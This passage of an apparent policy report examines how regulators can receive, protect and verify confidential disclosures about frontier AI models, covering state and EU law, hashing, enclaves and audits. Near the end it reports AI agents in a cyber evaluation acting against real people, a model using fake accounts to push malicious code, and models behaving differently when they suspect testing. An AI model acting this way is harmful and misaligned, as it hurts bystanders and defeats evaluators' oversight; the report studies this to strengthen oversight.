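An official could do almost nothing with that. Fenmoor might instead explain that up to 2,000 copies work together, that staff approve every training run but read only a small part of the code the copies write, and that it considers the risk low because the copies cannot reach the model's weights. This version is not much longer, but it gives the regulator two concerns, the number of copies and the unread code, and a claim about access to the weights that it can check.

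The duty also applies only to assessments that the developer has made. Fenmoor must describe in its framework how it assesses risks from internal use, so it cannot ignore them, but it decides how often and how thoroughly to assess them. Because the laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, developers can also leave other important developments unreported. If Larkspur 2 doubled the speed of Fenmoor's research, Fenmoor would not have to report this unless its assessment treated the speedup as a catastrophic risk. The reporting provisions give neither regulator an express right to see the full assessment behind a summary.

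New York's act authorizes its regulator to make rules, which might set minimum contents for each summary. A useful minimum would be the internal-use details in the Larkspur 2 entry, the latest test results, any failures of control and what has changed since the last summary. Fenmoor would already have most of this if it were managing the risk properly.

### Legal protection for confidential filings

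The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* reproduces the main EU rule on confidentiality, which covers the AI Office, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the AI Act. Counsel Stack, a legal database, sets out the California provisions. The New York column comes from Assembly Bill 9449, which rewrote the RAISE Act.

| Protection | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
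| Information covered | Everything officials obtain under the Act, including source code | Internal-use summaries | Internal-use summaries |
| Who may see it | People involved in applying the Act | Staff with a "specific need to know" | Staff "authorized to know" |
| Duty to guard it | "Adequate and effective" cybersecurity | "All necessary precautions" | "All reasonable precautions" |
| Public requests for it | Officials must protect trade secrets | Exempt from the public-records law | Exempt, but with a faulty citation |
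| Deletion | When officials no longer need it | Reporting provisions set no rule | Reporting provisions set no rule |

California's wording is stricter than New York's. Its "need to know" rule excludes a senior official who has no use for the summary, but New York's office could authorise that official to see it. Both states also exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and California exempts whistleblowers' reports too.

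Article 78 covers far more information than the state rules but does not exempt it outright from public requests. Under the EU's general law on access to documents, the Commission can refuse to release commercially sensitive documents unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Fenmoor would very likely keep its secrets, but the Commission might have to explain why the public interest did not require their release.

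A rival's lawyers might also see some of the information Fenmoor gives the regulator in confidence. If the Commission proposed to fine another company and had Fenmoor's documents in its file, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) would let the accused company see the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with Fenmoor's secrets redacted. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts could read the whole file unredacted, as long as they did not work for the accused company and promised not to pass anything on. They would have to notify the Commission if they joined that company or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation's end. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them. This is a fair compromise, since a company facing a large fine needs to be able to test the evidence.

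### New York's misplaced citation

Section 1422 of the New York State Legislature's bill contains the duty to send internal-use summaries. The same section exempts reports of internal-use assessments "pursuant to" section 1421 from public-records requests, but section 1421 deals with the documents that developers publish.

This looks like a copying error. California's law puts both the publication duties and the duty to send summaries in section 22757.12, which its exemption correctly cites. New York moved the duty to send summaries to its reporting section, but its exemption still seems to cite the publication section.

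If the signed act keeps the bill's wording, a journalist could request Fenmoor's summaries and argue that the exemption does not cover them, though the argument would probably fail. Section 1421 requires developers to describe how they assess internal-use risks, so a court could treat the assessments as made under that section even though Fenmoor sends the summaries under section 1422. The legislature also told the office to create a confidential channel for these summaries, which would make little sense if anyone could obtain them on request.

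Even if the journalist won that point, the general exceptions in New York's Freedom of Information Law would still cover trade secrets and information that could endanger someone's life or safety. But these exceptions protect only particular passages, so Fenmoor and the state might have to defend a summary line by line. Another clause, which doesn't cite section 1421, exempts any report that the office passes to another government body. The attorney general's copy of a summary could therefore have clearer protection than the original. The mistake is unlikely to expose much, but a cautious company might write vaguer summaries until the legislature corrected the number.

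### Voluntary testing in the United States and Britain

Government institutes learn about some models by testing them before release, with the developer's consent. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with its predecessor in 2024. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements on national-security testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (cited in Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models*, 2026).

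The White House then extended the voluntary approach in June, when President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's opinion article *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that by July officials were negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models. Officials finalised a testing framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

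It is unclear how voluntary this is. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, a company that declined a review would take a considerable risk.

Britain's AISI also depends on frontier developers' consent, since no British law requires them to submit their models. It still gets early access to important ones, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

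A government that tests a model can discover things the developer does not know and so could not include in a summary of its own assessments. If AISI ran Larkspur 2 on its cyber ranges, it might find an attack that Fenmoor's evaluators had missed. Voluntary access is also quick to arrange and can cover a new danger before legislators have defined it. But a company can decide which version to submit and when, and it can withhold a model it plans to use only internally. The least cautious developer also has the most reason to refuse. Voluntary testing therefore works better as a supplement to compulsory filings than as a replacement for them.

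### Reporting how companies use AI to develop AI

In October 2026 ARI proposed that companies be required to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the proposal as a way to give the US government a closer view of this work while a federal task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, shaped the government's relationship with developers.

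*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, Americans for Responsible Innovation's August 2026 blueprint for a federal law, explains how such a system could work. The law would cover developers that have begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The spending test would cover well-funded startups with no customers, which the states' revenue test misses.

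ARI bases its reporting timetable on American securities law, under which public companies file results every quarter and report major events in between. An AI developer would file confidential figures each quarter and an extra report within four business days of discovering a material change. The main figures would be ones an auditor could check, such as the share of computing that goes to research done by AI without human involvement. Estimates of how many hours of human work the AI had replaced would only supplement these figures, because each company would calculate the estimates differently.

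Developers would also report what share of their AI's work a person had reviewed, because the number of reviewed changes alone could mislead a regulator. Suppose an AI made 10,000 changes to a developer's research code in the spring and staff reviewed 20% of them. If it made 50,000 changes in the summer and staff reviewed 5%, the number of reviewed changes would rise from 2,000 to 2,500, but the number of unreviewed changes would rise from 8,000 to 47,500.

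A high review rate does not prove that the reviews were good, so ARI would also have companies report whether reviewers can intervene before the AI's work is used, whether they have enough time and information to judge it, and whether people keep real control over decisions.

ARI gives three reasons for singling out the use of AI to automate AI research. First, it could speed up progress in every dangerous area at once and outpace safety standards. Second, human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows, so reporting is easier to set up early. Third, nobody knows whether AI that improves AI will produce runaway progress or stall, and companies hold much of the evidence and have good reasons to keep it private.

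These are good reasons, and the states' summaries are not enough, since a company can automate most of its research without concluding that a catastrophe is likely. The difficulty is in defining what to measure. A company could lower its "autonomous" share by having an employee click "approve" on each experiment, and a share of computing does not show whether the AI is producing important ideas or running routine tests. ARI would leave the detailed measurement rules to the regulator, which could correct such problems faster than Congress but would need staff who understand AI research. Under the proposal, no company would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, although the findings could lead to stricter reporting duties.

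Companies would have to publish summaries only of their figures on safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers the most useful to the public and the least commercially sensitive. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, another policy organisation, puts more weight on openness. It recommends that companies and industry bodies publicly share information about trends and risks in automated research, and that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year. Publishing figures would let outside researchers join the debate about runaway progress. But rivals could learn from detailed figures which parts of research are worth automating first, so companies would still need to file those confidentially.

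### Whether confidential channels serve the public

Critics argue that confidential disclosure keeps voters uninformed and makes it easier for companies to capture the regulator, so that officials serve the firms they supervise. Officials who deal with the same few companies every week may start to see problems as the companies do, and some will hope to work for them later. Large developers will also pay the running costs of New York's regulator. If outsiders cannot read the filings, they cannot tell whether the regulator ignored a warning.

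Oxford Law Blogs (2025) applies this criticism to Article 78, arguing that regulators must meet a high and undefined standard, "strictly necessary", to get information, whereas a company can often obstruct access just by claiming confidentiality. The second claim understates the regulator's own access. A provider must answer a valid request under Article 91 even if the answer contains trade secrets, and it risks a large fine if it refuses. The criticism is stronger when applied to public access, because Article 78 has detailed duties to protect companies' secrets but gives citizens no right to a summary of what officials found.

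The usual reply is that without confidentiality, companies would often write worse reports. If Fenmoor expected its competitors to read its account of a control failure, its lawyers would remove the useful details. This argument is most convincing for voluntary schemes, where a company can stop reporting. It is weaker where the law compels disclosure, because legislators could specify the contents and punish omissions. Even then, a company has some freedom in how frankly it writes, and some details are too dangerous to publish however the law is drafted.

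To guard against capture, ARI's blueprint would rotate government examiners between companies, restrict their moves to and from the developers they examine, and end the whole system after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would review the system before Congress decided. A new examiner may need months to understand how a developer works, which is a drawback of rotation, but the other measures would have only minor drawbacks.

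None of these arguments justifies keeping the regulator's own rules secret. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House to release its testing framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the secrecy helps the large companies that have read the framework, while most open-source developers were left out of the preview. A small developer cannot prepare for a test it has never seen, and the public cannot judge whether passing it means anything. The government could have removed a few hazardous test questions and published the rest.

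Regulators could also publish more about their own work without exposing any company's secrets. Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* points out that the Commission's August requests were requests for information, not public findings. The Commission could later publish how many companies answered on time, which subjects it asked for more information about, and how many companies changed their practices as a result. California and New York could do the same for internal-use summaries, which would let voters know whether anyone had read Fenmoor's summary without revealing what it said.

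## Protecting disclosed information from leaks and theft

Once Fenmoor sends a confidential report to the regulator, keeping the report secret depends on the regulator's computers and staff as well as Fenmoor's own. Hackers have broken into government stores of confidential business files, so officials should collect as little as they can and inspect the most dangerous material where it is already held.

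### Who might obtain a regulator's files

| Who | How they might get the files | What they would want |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence services | Hacking, or recruiting an official | Training methods; weak points in a developer's security |
| Criminals | Stolen passwords or software flaws | A ransom; ways past a model's safeguards |
| Rival developers | Public-records requests, or hiring a former official | Compute, data and design choices |
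| Careless staff | Sending a file to the wrong person | Nothing, but the file gets out anyway |
| Departing staff | Keeping copies | An advantage in the next job, or revenge |
| Parties to lawsuits | Court orders | Evidence against the developer |
| Journalists and campaigners | Public-records requests | Evidence about the developer or the regulator |

Confidentiality laws can block a records request or punish an official who leaks, but they don't stop hackers. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, suffered two serious cyberattacks in 2026.

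In March, an intruder got into European Commission systems through Trivy, a security-scanning tool that hackers had tampered with. According to CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, the Commission had received the altered version through a normal software update. The intruder obtained an access key on 19 March, and the Commission's security staff received the first alerts five days later. On 28 March, the extortion group ShinyHunters published 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data from websites belonging to up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service.

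The Commission detected the other attack on 22 October. A month later a spokesperson confirmed that names and email addresses had leaked from a training website but would not say whether the attack was under control, according to ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026). The Commission suspects a group backed by China, according to Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (2026). Neither CERT-EU nor ABC News mentions any loss of AI Office files, and the Commission said the March attack did not affect its internal systems.

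The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026) reports that hackers broke into a system for analysing public information, affecting the CIA and at least two other agencies. The hackers probably used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer made public in July. Classified material was not at risk, which is a reason to keep the most sensitive AI filings on classified networks. State regulators would probably need federal help to do that.

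### Why a central registry is a richer target

Suppose ten developers each keep their own file, and each has a 2% chance of having it stolen in a given year. On average, thieves steal 0.2 files a year. If the developers also send copies to a registry with the same 2% chance of a break-in, the average doubles to 0.4, because the developers still have their own copies. The chance of losing all ten files in one year rises from practically zero to 2%, assuming that break-ins at the developers are unrelated.

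The risk of theft from the registry is probably higher than 2%, since a thief would put more effort into stealing ten files than one. The files are also more useful together, because a foreign laboratory could compare them to find out which training methods get the most from a given amount of compute, or which developer has the weakest security.

A breach of a US registry of dangerous chemical sites shows how disclosed information can be put at risk. Facilities used an online tool to send the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) their security plans and assessments of their weak points. Intruders got into the tool between 23 and 26 January 2024 and may have seen both kinds of document, according to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*. SecurityWeek reports that they used a flaw in a remote-access product that CISA had warned the public about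 days earlier. The tool "contains many datasets", according to the official notice to Congress quoted in a letter from Senator Grassley.

CISA found no evidence that the intruders took any data. According to The Record, the agency had encrypted everything in the tool and kept the keys out of the intruders' reach. This is one of the cheapest protections, and an AI registry should use it for fields such as Larkspur 2's security weaknesses and the known ways to bypass its safeguards.

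### Leaving the material with the developer

Information that a regulator never collects cannot be leaked or stolen from it, which is partly why McKernon and colleagues wanted a minimal registry. Hadfield and colleagues would have left both the models and the training data with developers.

Protection matters most for model weights. If Larkspur 2 has 2 trillion parameters at two bytes each, its weights take up 4 terabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. A thief with that drive and enough computers could run the model and train away its safeguards. Officials can answer nearly all their questions without holding a copy of the weights.

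Officials have several other ways to examine a model. For example, an official might want to check Fenmoor's report that Larkspur 2 passed 120 of 200 cyber tasks.

| Access | What the official gets | What the official can check | What a thief could take from the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written summary | A few pages on the method and result | Whether the figures agree with each other and with earlier filings | The summary |
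| On-site reading room | A view of the full test logs on Fenmoor's computers | Whether the logs show 120 passes with the stated tools and limits | The official's notes |
| Supervised remote access | A login for running new tests while Fenmoor's staff watch | Whether fresh tasks give a similar result | The new results, and the login until Fenmoor cancels it |
| Full transfer | The weights, software and logs | Almost anything, without Fenmoor's help | The model itself |

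A reading room gives the regulator the most useful access for a modest risk. The official can read what the model did on each task, and a later break-in at the regulator would expose only the official's notes. Fenmoor could try to leave awkward logs out of the room, so the official should get a complete index and choose which logs to read.

Remote access provides stronger evidence because the official can try tasks that Fenmoor hasn't seen. But Fenmoor sees the tasks once the official runs them and could train the next version on them. A government also may not want any company to read its questions about biological weapons. Full transfer of the model avoids these problems but creates a serious security risk. It is justifiable only for a few secret tests on isolated government computers, with the government's copy deleted afterwards.

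Leaving files with a developer has its own drawback, which is that the developer could change them before an official arrives.

### Fixing a document with a hash

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a standard method, always produces 64 characters. Its code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while its code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to an unknown file, or to find two files with the same code. A developer can therefore commit itself to a document without showing it to anyone:

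1. On 1 June, Fenmoor finishes its assessment of internal-use risks and computes the file's hash.
2. It sends the 64 characters to the regulator, which records the date. The file stays at Fenmoor.
3. In December, after an accident, the regulator asks for the assessment, and Fenmoor hands it over.
4. An official computes the hash of that file and compares it with the one from June.

If the codes match, this file is identical to the one Fenmoor had in June. Otherwise, Fenmoor has changed something or produced the wrong file.

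A matching hash does not prove that the assessment was honest. Fenmoor could write a reassuring version and an alarming one, send hashes of both, and later reveal whichever suited it. The regulator should therefore accept only one hash for each numbered document. It also needs a penalty for developers that claim to have lost the file, because officials cannot reconstruct the assessment from its hash.

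Short facts need extra protection. Suppose Fenmoor sends a hash of its parameter count, rounded to two significant figures, and a rival steals the hash. There are only about 360 possible values between 1 billion and 10 trillion, so the rival can hash them all in less than a second and find the match. Hashing the exact count wouldn't help much, since a graphics card that computes 10 billion hashes a second could try every whole number up to 10 trillion in about 17 minutes.

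Fenmoor can prevent this guessing by adding a long random string, called a salt, to the number before hashing it. With 256 random bits, the rival would have to try about 10^77 possible strings for each parameter count. Fenmoor keeps the salt secret and reveals it with the number when an official needs to check. It must use a new salt for each fact, because revealing a shared salt would make the other facts guessable again.

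Fenmoor can also commit to the contents of an entire registry entry with one hash, using a Merkle tree. It salts and hashes each field, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating the pairing until one hash remains. To reveal one field of a 32-field entry while keeping the rest secret, Fenmoor would show the official that field, its salt and five other hashes, from which the official can recompute the final hash.

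### Testing a secret model inside an enclave

A secure hardware enclave is an isolated part of a computer that encrypts its own memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read its contents. The chip also signs a hash of the software the enclave has loaded. Outsiders can compare this hash with that of the published software to confirm that the enclave is running what its operator promised.

Remote access requires one side to show its secrets to the other. An enclave could solve this problem. A government would load its secret questions and Fenmoor its weights, and only the score would come out.

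Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype of this at the University of Cambridge (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). The enclave signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the model, the test software and the questions, then publishes it in a public log. A customer who later uses the model through an enclave can check that it is the model the auditor tested.

In one experiment, a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters ran on Amazon's enclaves and received 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. It processed 1.8 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed version on a graphics chip outside an enclave. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Most of this 48-fold difference came from the general-purpose processors in Amazon's enclaves, which are slow at AI work. The enclave itself only about doubled the cost. The compressed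 model scored 51% on a general-knowledge test, against 59% for the uncompressed one.

Schnabl and colleagues think that enclaves on suitable graphics chips could reduce the overhead to about five times. Scale is a harder problem, because their compressed model takes up about 4 gigabytes and Larkspur 2, compressed in the same way, would take up about 1,000 gigabytes. It would have to run across many graphics chips, which the enclave mode they considered for Nvidia's H100 did not support.

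Both sides also have to trust the company that made the enclave, and researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware. Even a perfect enclave would give officials only a score, so they would still need the reading room to find out why the model failed. The method suits a small set of secret questions, which is roughly what a government's biological-weapons test would contain.

### Proving a result without showing the weights

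A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, you could convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, are different colours. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who saw no difference would guess correctly 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the friend knows that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

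Fenmoor could use the same idea for Larkspur 2. It would first commit to the weights, much as with a salted hash. When an official sent a question, Fenmoor would return the model's answer and a proof that the committed weights had produced it. The official could check the proof without seeing the weights.

The proofs are short, but producing them takes a lot of computing. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an existing system, took 388 seconds to produce a 183-kilobyte proof and 2.4 seconds to check it, using a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method is far faster because it spot-checks the model's calculations, and checking takes about 12 milliseconds. But its proofs are larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, and include some of the weights, so each check reveals a small part of the model.

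Other researchers are trying to spread the work across many computers. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a system that proves each layer of a network separately and links the layers with hashes. Each layer's proof is about 6.9 kilobytes for layers up to 768 values wide, but the layers in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 are 4,096 wide.

Similar proofs could support claims about training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds on a 512-token passage for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Some of these times are estimates interpolated between measurements or fitted to them. Committing to the weights took roughly another two minutes per billion parameters. At that rate, committing to Larkspur 2's weights would take about three days, which is tolerable for a model that took months to train. But the proving times are for only 512 tokens, and Larkspur 2's training data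 contains 40 trillion.

None of these systems could cover a test like Larkspur 2's cyber evaluation, which allowed up to a billion tokens in total. Zero-knowledge proofs are much more practical for simple numbers. Fenmoor could commit to its exact training compute and prove with little computation that the figure lies between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26. An auditor would still have to check whether the committed figure was true.

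### How nuclear inspectors and drug regulators handle secrets

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, often has to inspect things it must not copy. Its standard safeguards agreement, from the early 1970s, lets a country ask the agency to examine especially sensitive design information on the country's own premises, as long as inspectors can examine it again later. Under a later protocol, a country can also arrange "managed access", for example by covering equipment that inspectors do not need to see, as long as they can still do their job.

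A reading room at Fenmoor would work in much the same way, but another nuclear inspection method is less useful for AI models. Inspectors leave seals and cameras so they can tell on the next visit whether anyone has moved the material. A hash can similarly show whether a file has changed, but it cannot reveal theft, because copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged.

Drug regulators, by contrast, collect nearly everything, including trial results and manufacturing details, because they have to decide whether to approve each drug and may need to reanalyse the data themselves. None of the frontier AI laws requires approval before release, so AI regulators have a much weaker case for collecting that much information.

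They could still adopt the "drug master file" system, which lets the supplier of an ingredient in the United States send its recipe straight to the Food and Drug Administration. Officials consult the recipe when they review a customer's drug, without showing it to the customer. A data supplier or outside tester could likewise send its secrets directly to an AI regulator, so that Fenmoor would not have to hold them or guess how much to redact.

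A drug regulator's files can be an attractive target for hackers. In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency learned that intruders had accessed documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted about their COVID-19 vaccine. The companies said their own systems had not been breached, according to the security company Bitdefender. RAPS reports that the attack affected only one of the agency's IT applications, but that the intruders also obtained documents from Moderna's early discussions with the agency.

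Some of the documents then appeared online. EMA found that the culprits had altered some of its emails about vaccine evaluations before publishing them, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. A company with excellent security can therefore still lose its secrets through a regulator, and the public may see an altered version of them. A regulator that hashes its emails beforehand can detect such changes, but to convince outsiders it would also have to publish the real emails.

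### Encrypting what regulators still collect

Regulators will have to hold some sensitive files even if they follow all of this advice. They can limit the damage from a leak or theft by giving each official only the files needed for a task, logging every time someone opens one, and cancelling access on the day someone leaves. They should also delete the details of a security weakness soon after the developer fixes it.

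The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found make encryption harder to rely on. The government has not named the affected algorithms, but Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the problem is in 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of today's internet traffic. The National Security Agency (NSA) told organisations to look for systems that use these curves, but did not list RSA, an older method, or certain larger curves. The reasoning is careful, but the government has not confirmed the conclusion.

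If it is correct, some zero-knowledge proofs are also in doubt, because many rely on elliptic curves and a developer that could break the curve might be able to forge a proof. Hashes such as SHA-256 use different mathematics. Nothing in the advice that Valsorda quotes suggests a problem with them, but that advice mostly concerns other kinds of cryptography.

The most urgent risk is to files on their way to the regulator. A foreign intelligence service could copy Fenmoor's encrypted report as it crossed the internet and keep it until it could decrypt it. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect data for this purpose, and a regulator cannot delete their copies. Regulators should therefore accept confidential filings only over connections that use post-quantum encryption, which is already widely available for web traffic. New York can require this from its first quarterly summaries in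 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their most critical systems to post-quantum encryption first, and regulators should give their filing portals the same priority.

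## Checking whether disclosures are true and complete

A filing can reach the regulator safely and still be wrong. Fenmoor's entry for Larkspur 2 could mislead officials in four ways, and a check that catches one may miss the others.

| Failure | Example | Check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The entry gives 120 passes in the cyber test, but the logs show 150 | Comparing the entry with the logs |
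| Omission | Fenmoor ran a second biology test, got a worrying result and left it out | A report by an employee, or an audit of all the tests Fenmoor ran |
| Outdated entry | Customers can now run 200 copies together, but the entry still gives a limit of 20 | Comparing the entry with the product on sale |
| Honest result from a weak test | The biology test used only written tasks and missed practical skills that the model has | A new test by someone else |

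Before officials respond to a problem with a disclosure, they need to know whether the developer lied or honestly reported a weak test. A fine is suitable for lying, but a developer that reported honestly needs a better test, and fining it would give other developers a reason to test less.

### Comparing a filing with public evidence

The easiest check needs no special access. An official could open a customer account with Fenmoor and find out in a few minutes how many copies it lets customers run. Officials in different governments could also compare what Fenmoor told each of them about the same model.

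In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, reviewed OpenAI's compliance with SB 53 by comparing the company's commitments with what it had published about its Astra models. The group said OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on the danger of losing control of a model, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). If the commitment is part of the framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow, breaking it could violate the law.

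The method cannot show whether OpenAI carried out the assessments. A missing document might never have existed, or it might be on an internal server, and only someone with the power to demand it could find out which. As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have penalised any company under SB 53, so it is unclear how strictly a court would read such a commitment.

### Reading the developer's records

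Officials usually need the test logs to catch a false statement about a test. The European Commission can demand these logs under the AI Act. California and New York would have to rely on the general investigative powers of their attorneys general or on the developer's cooperation.

Officials can check a random sample of logs instead of reading them all. Suppose Fenmoor wrongly marked 20 of its 200 cyber attempts as failures. An official who read 30 randomly chosen logs would have a 97% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If Fenmoor had mismarked only two attempts, the chance would be 28%. A small sample is therefore likely to miss isolated errors, which is usually acceptable because it is likely to catch errors widespread enough to change the result.

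Omissions are harder to find because the official has to notice that a log is missing. One way to do this is to start from the hardware records. If they show that Fenmoor's chips ran Larkspur 2 for three days in August on a job that matches no listed test, training run or product, the official can ask what the job was. But the official can't tell from records alone, however many there are, that a test was too easy.

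### Repeating the tests

A government institute or an independent evaluator can catch a developer's weak test by running a better one. The evaluator needs access to the same version of the model, enough computing power to run the test properly and tasks that the developer has not seen. To test for dangerous capabilities, it usually also needs the safeguards switched off.

Suppose AISI gave Larkspur 2 another 50 cyber tasks of the same kind and it passed 39, or 78%, compared with the 60% that Fenmoor reported. The typical size of a gap due to chance is

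√(p₁ × (1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂ × (1 − p₂) / n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tasks. Here it comes to about 7 percentage points. The actual gap is 18 points, and luck alone would produce one that large less than once in 100 comparisons. Fenmoor's figure is therefore very probably too low, but the new test cannot show why. Fenmoor might have lied, or AISI might have given the model better tools. Officials would have to go back to the logs to find out.

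Evaluators also depend on access that a developer can withdraw. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly excluded AISI from pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so for any of its models (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). AISI did test a pre-release version of a later model, Mythos 5.2.

Testing can itself be dangerous. In August the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people outside the task. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its work around the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran and reconsidered their design. A government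 that relies on one testing body has to expect such pauses, and if the law made every release wait for that body, they would delay releases.

### When a model recognises the test

Repeating a test does not help much if the model behaves differently whenever it suspects it is being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example by staying within the limits of its task.

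A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and a model that does believe it may still behave as it would anywhere else. In the worst case, though, suspicion of testing could greatly weaken the evidence from an evaluation. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 trials and see no misbehaviour. Normally they could be about 95% confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of such situations. If the model suspected a test in 96% of the trials and always behaved well when it did, only the other 40 trials would provide any evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. The evaluators could then rule out only rates above about 7% with the same confidence.

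Experts can therefore disagree about what the same good result means. During an AISI test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI and Anthropic both found afterwards that it was the most aggressive of the models they examined. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models did better. The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested.

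Bad results are easier to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of that test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

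A passed alignment test should therefore carry less weight in a registry than a failed one. Developers know that models can suspect they are being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that awareness of evaluation may be more common than the company believes. A registry entry should record how often the model said it might be in a test, and report the result alongside the developer's observations of ordinary use, where the model has less reason to suspect one.

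### Audits and the White House Accord

An auditor examines how a company runs its safety work over a period, instead of checking one figure or one model. For Fenmoor, that would mean interviewing staff, reading minutes and incident records, sampling test logs and finding out whether anyone had overruled the safety team. An audit is the only outside check with a fair chance of catching all four failures. But if the auditor judges a company's conduct against the company's own framework, a company with a weak framework can pass easily.

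Illinois will require independent audits from 1 January 2028, and California may go further. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports on AB 1, a bill dated 7 December 2026 that would station independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill as bringing SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". An auditor who works in the building every day could notice changes that an annual visitor would miss, but might also start to think like the company's staff.

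The federal government is relying on a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which are listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

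- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance with the accord.

The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

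Oddly, the auditors will start a month before the companies must have any minimum standards to be audited against, and the companies will write those standards themselves. Stan points out that the auditors have no set finish date. The dated commitments also don't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor may see or who will read the findings. Meeting the deadline would show that six companies can each sign a contract within four weeks, which is a start but would reveal little about safety.

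There is good evidence from another industry that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

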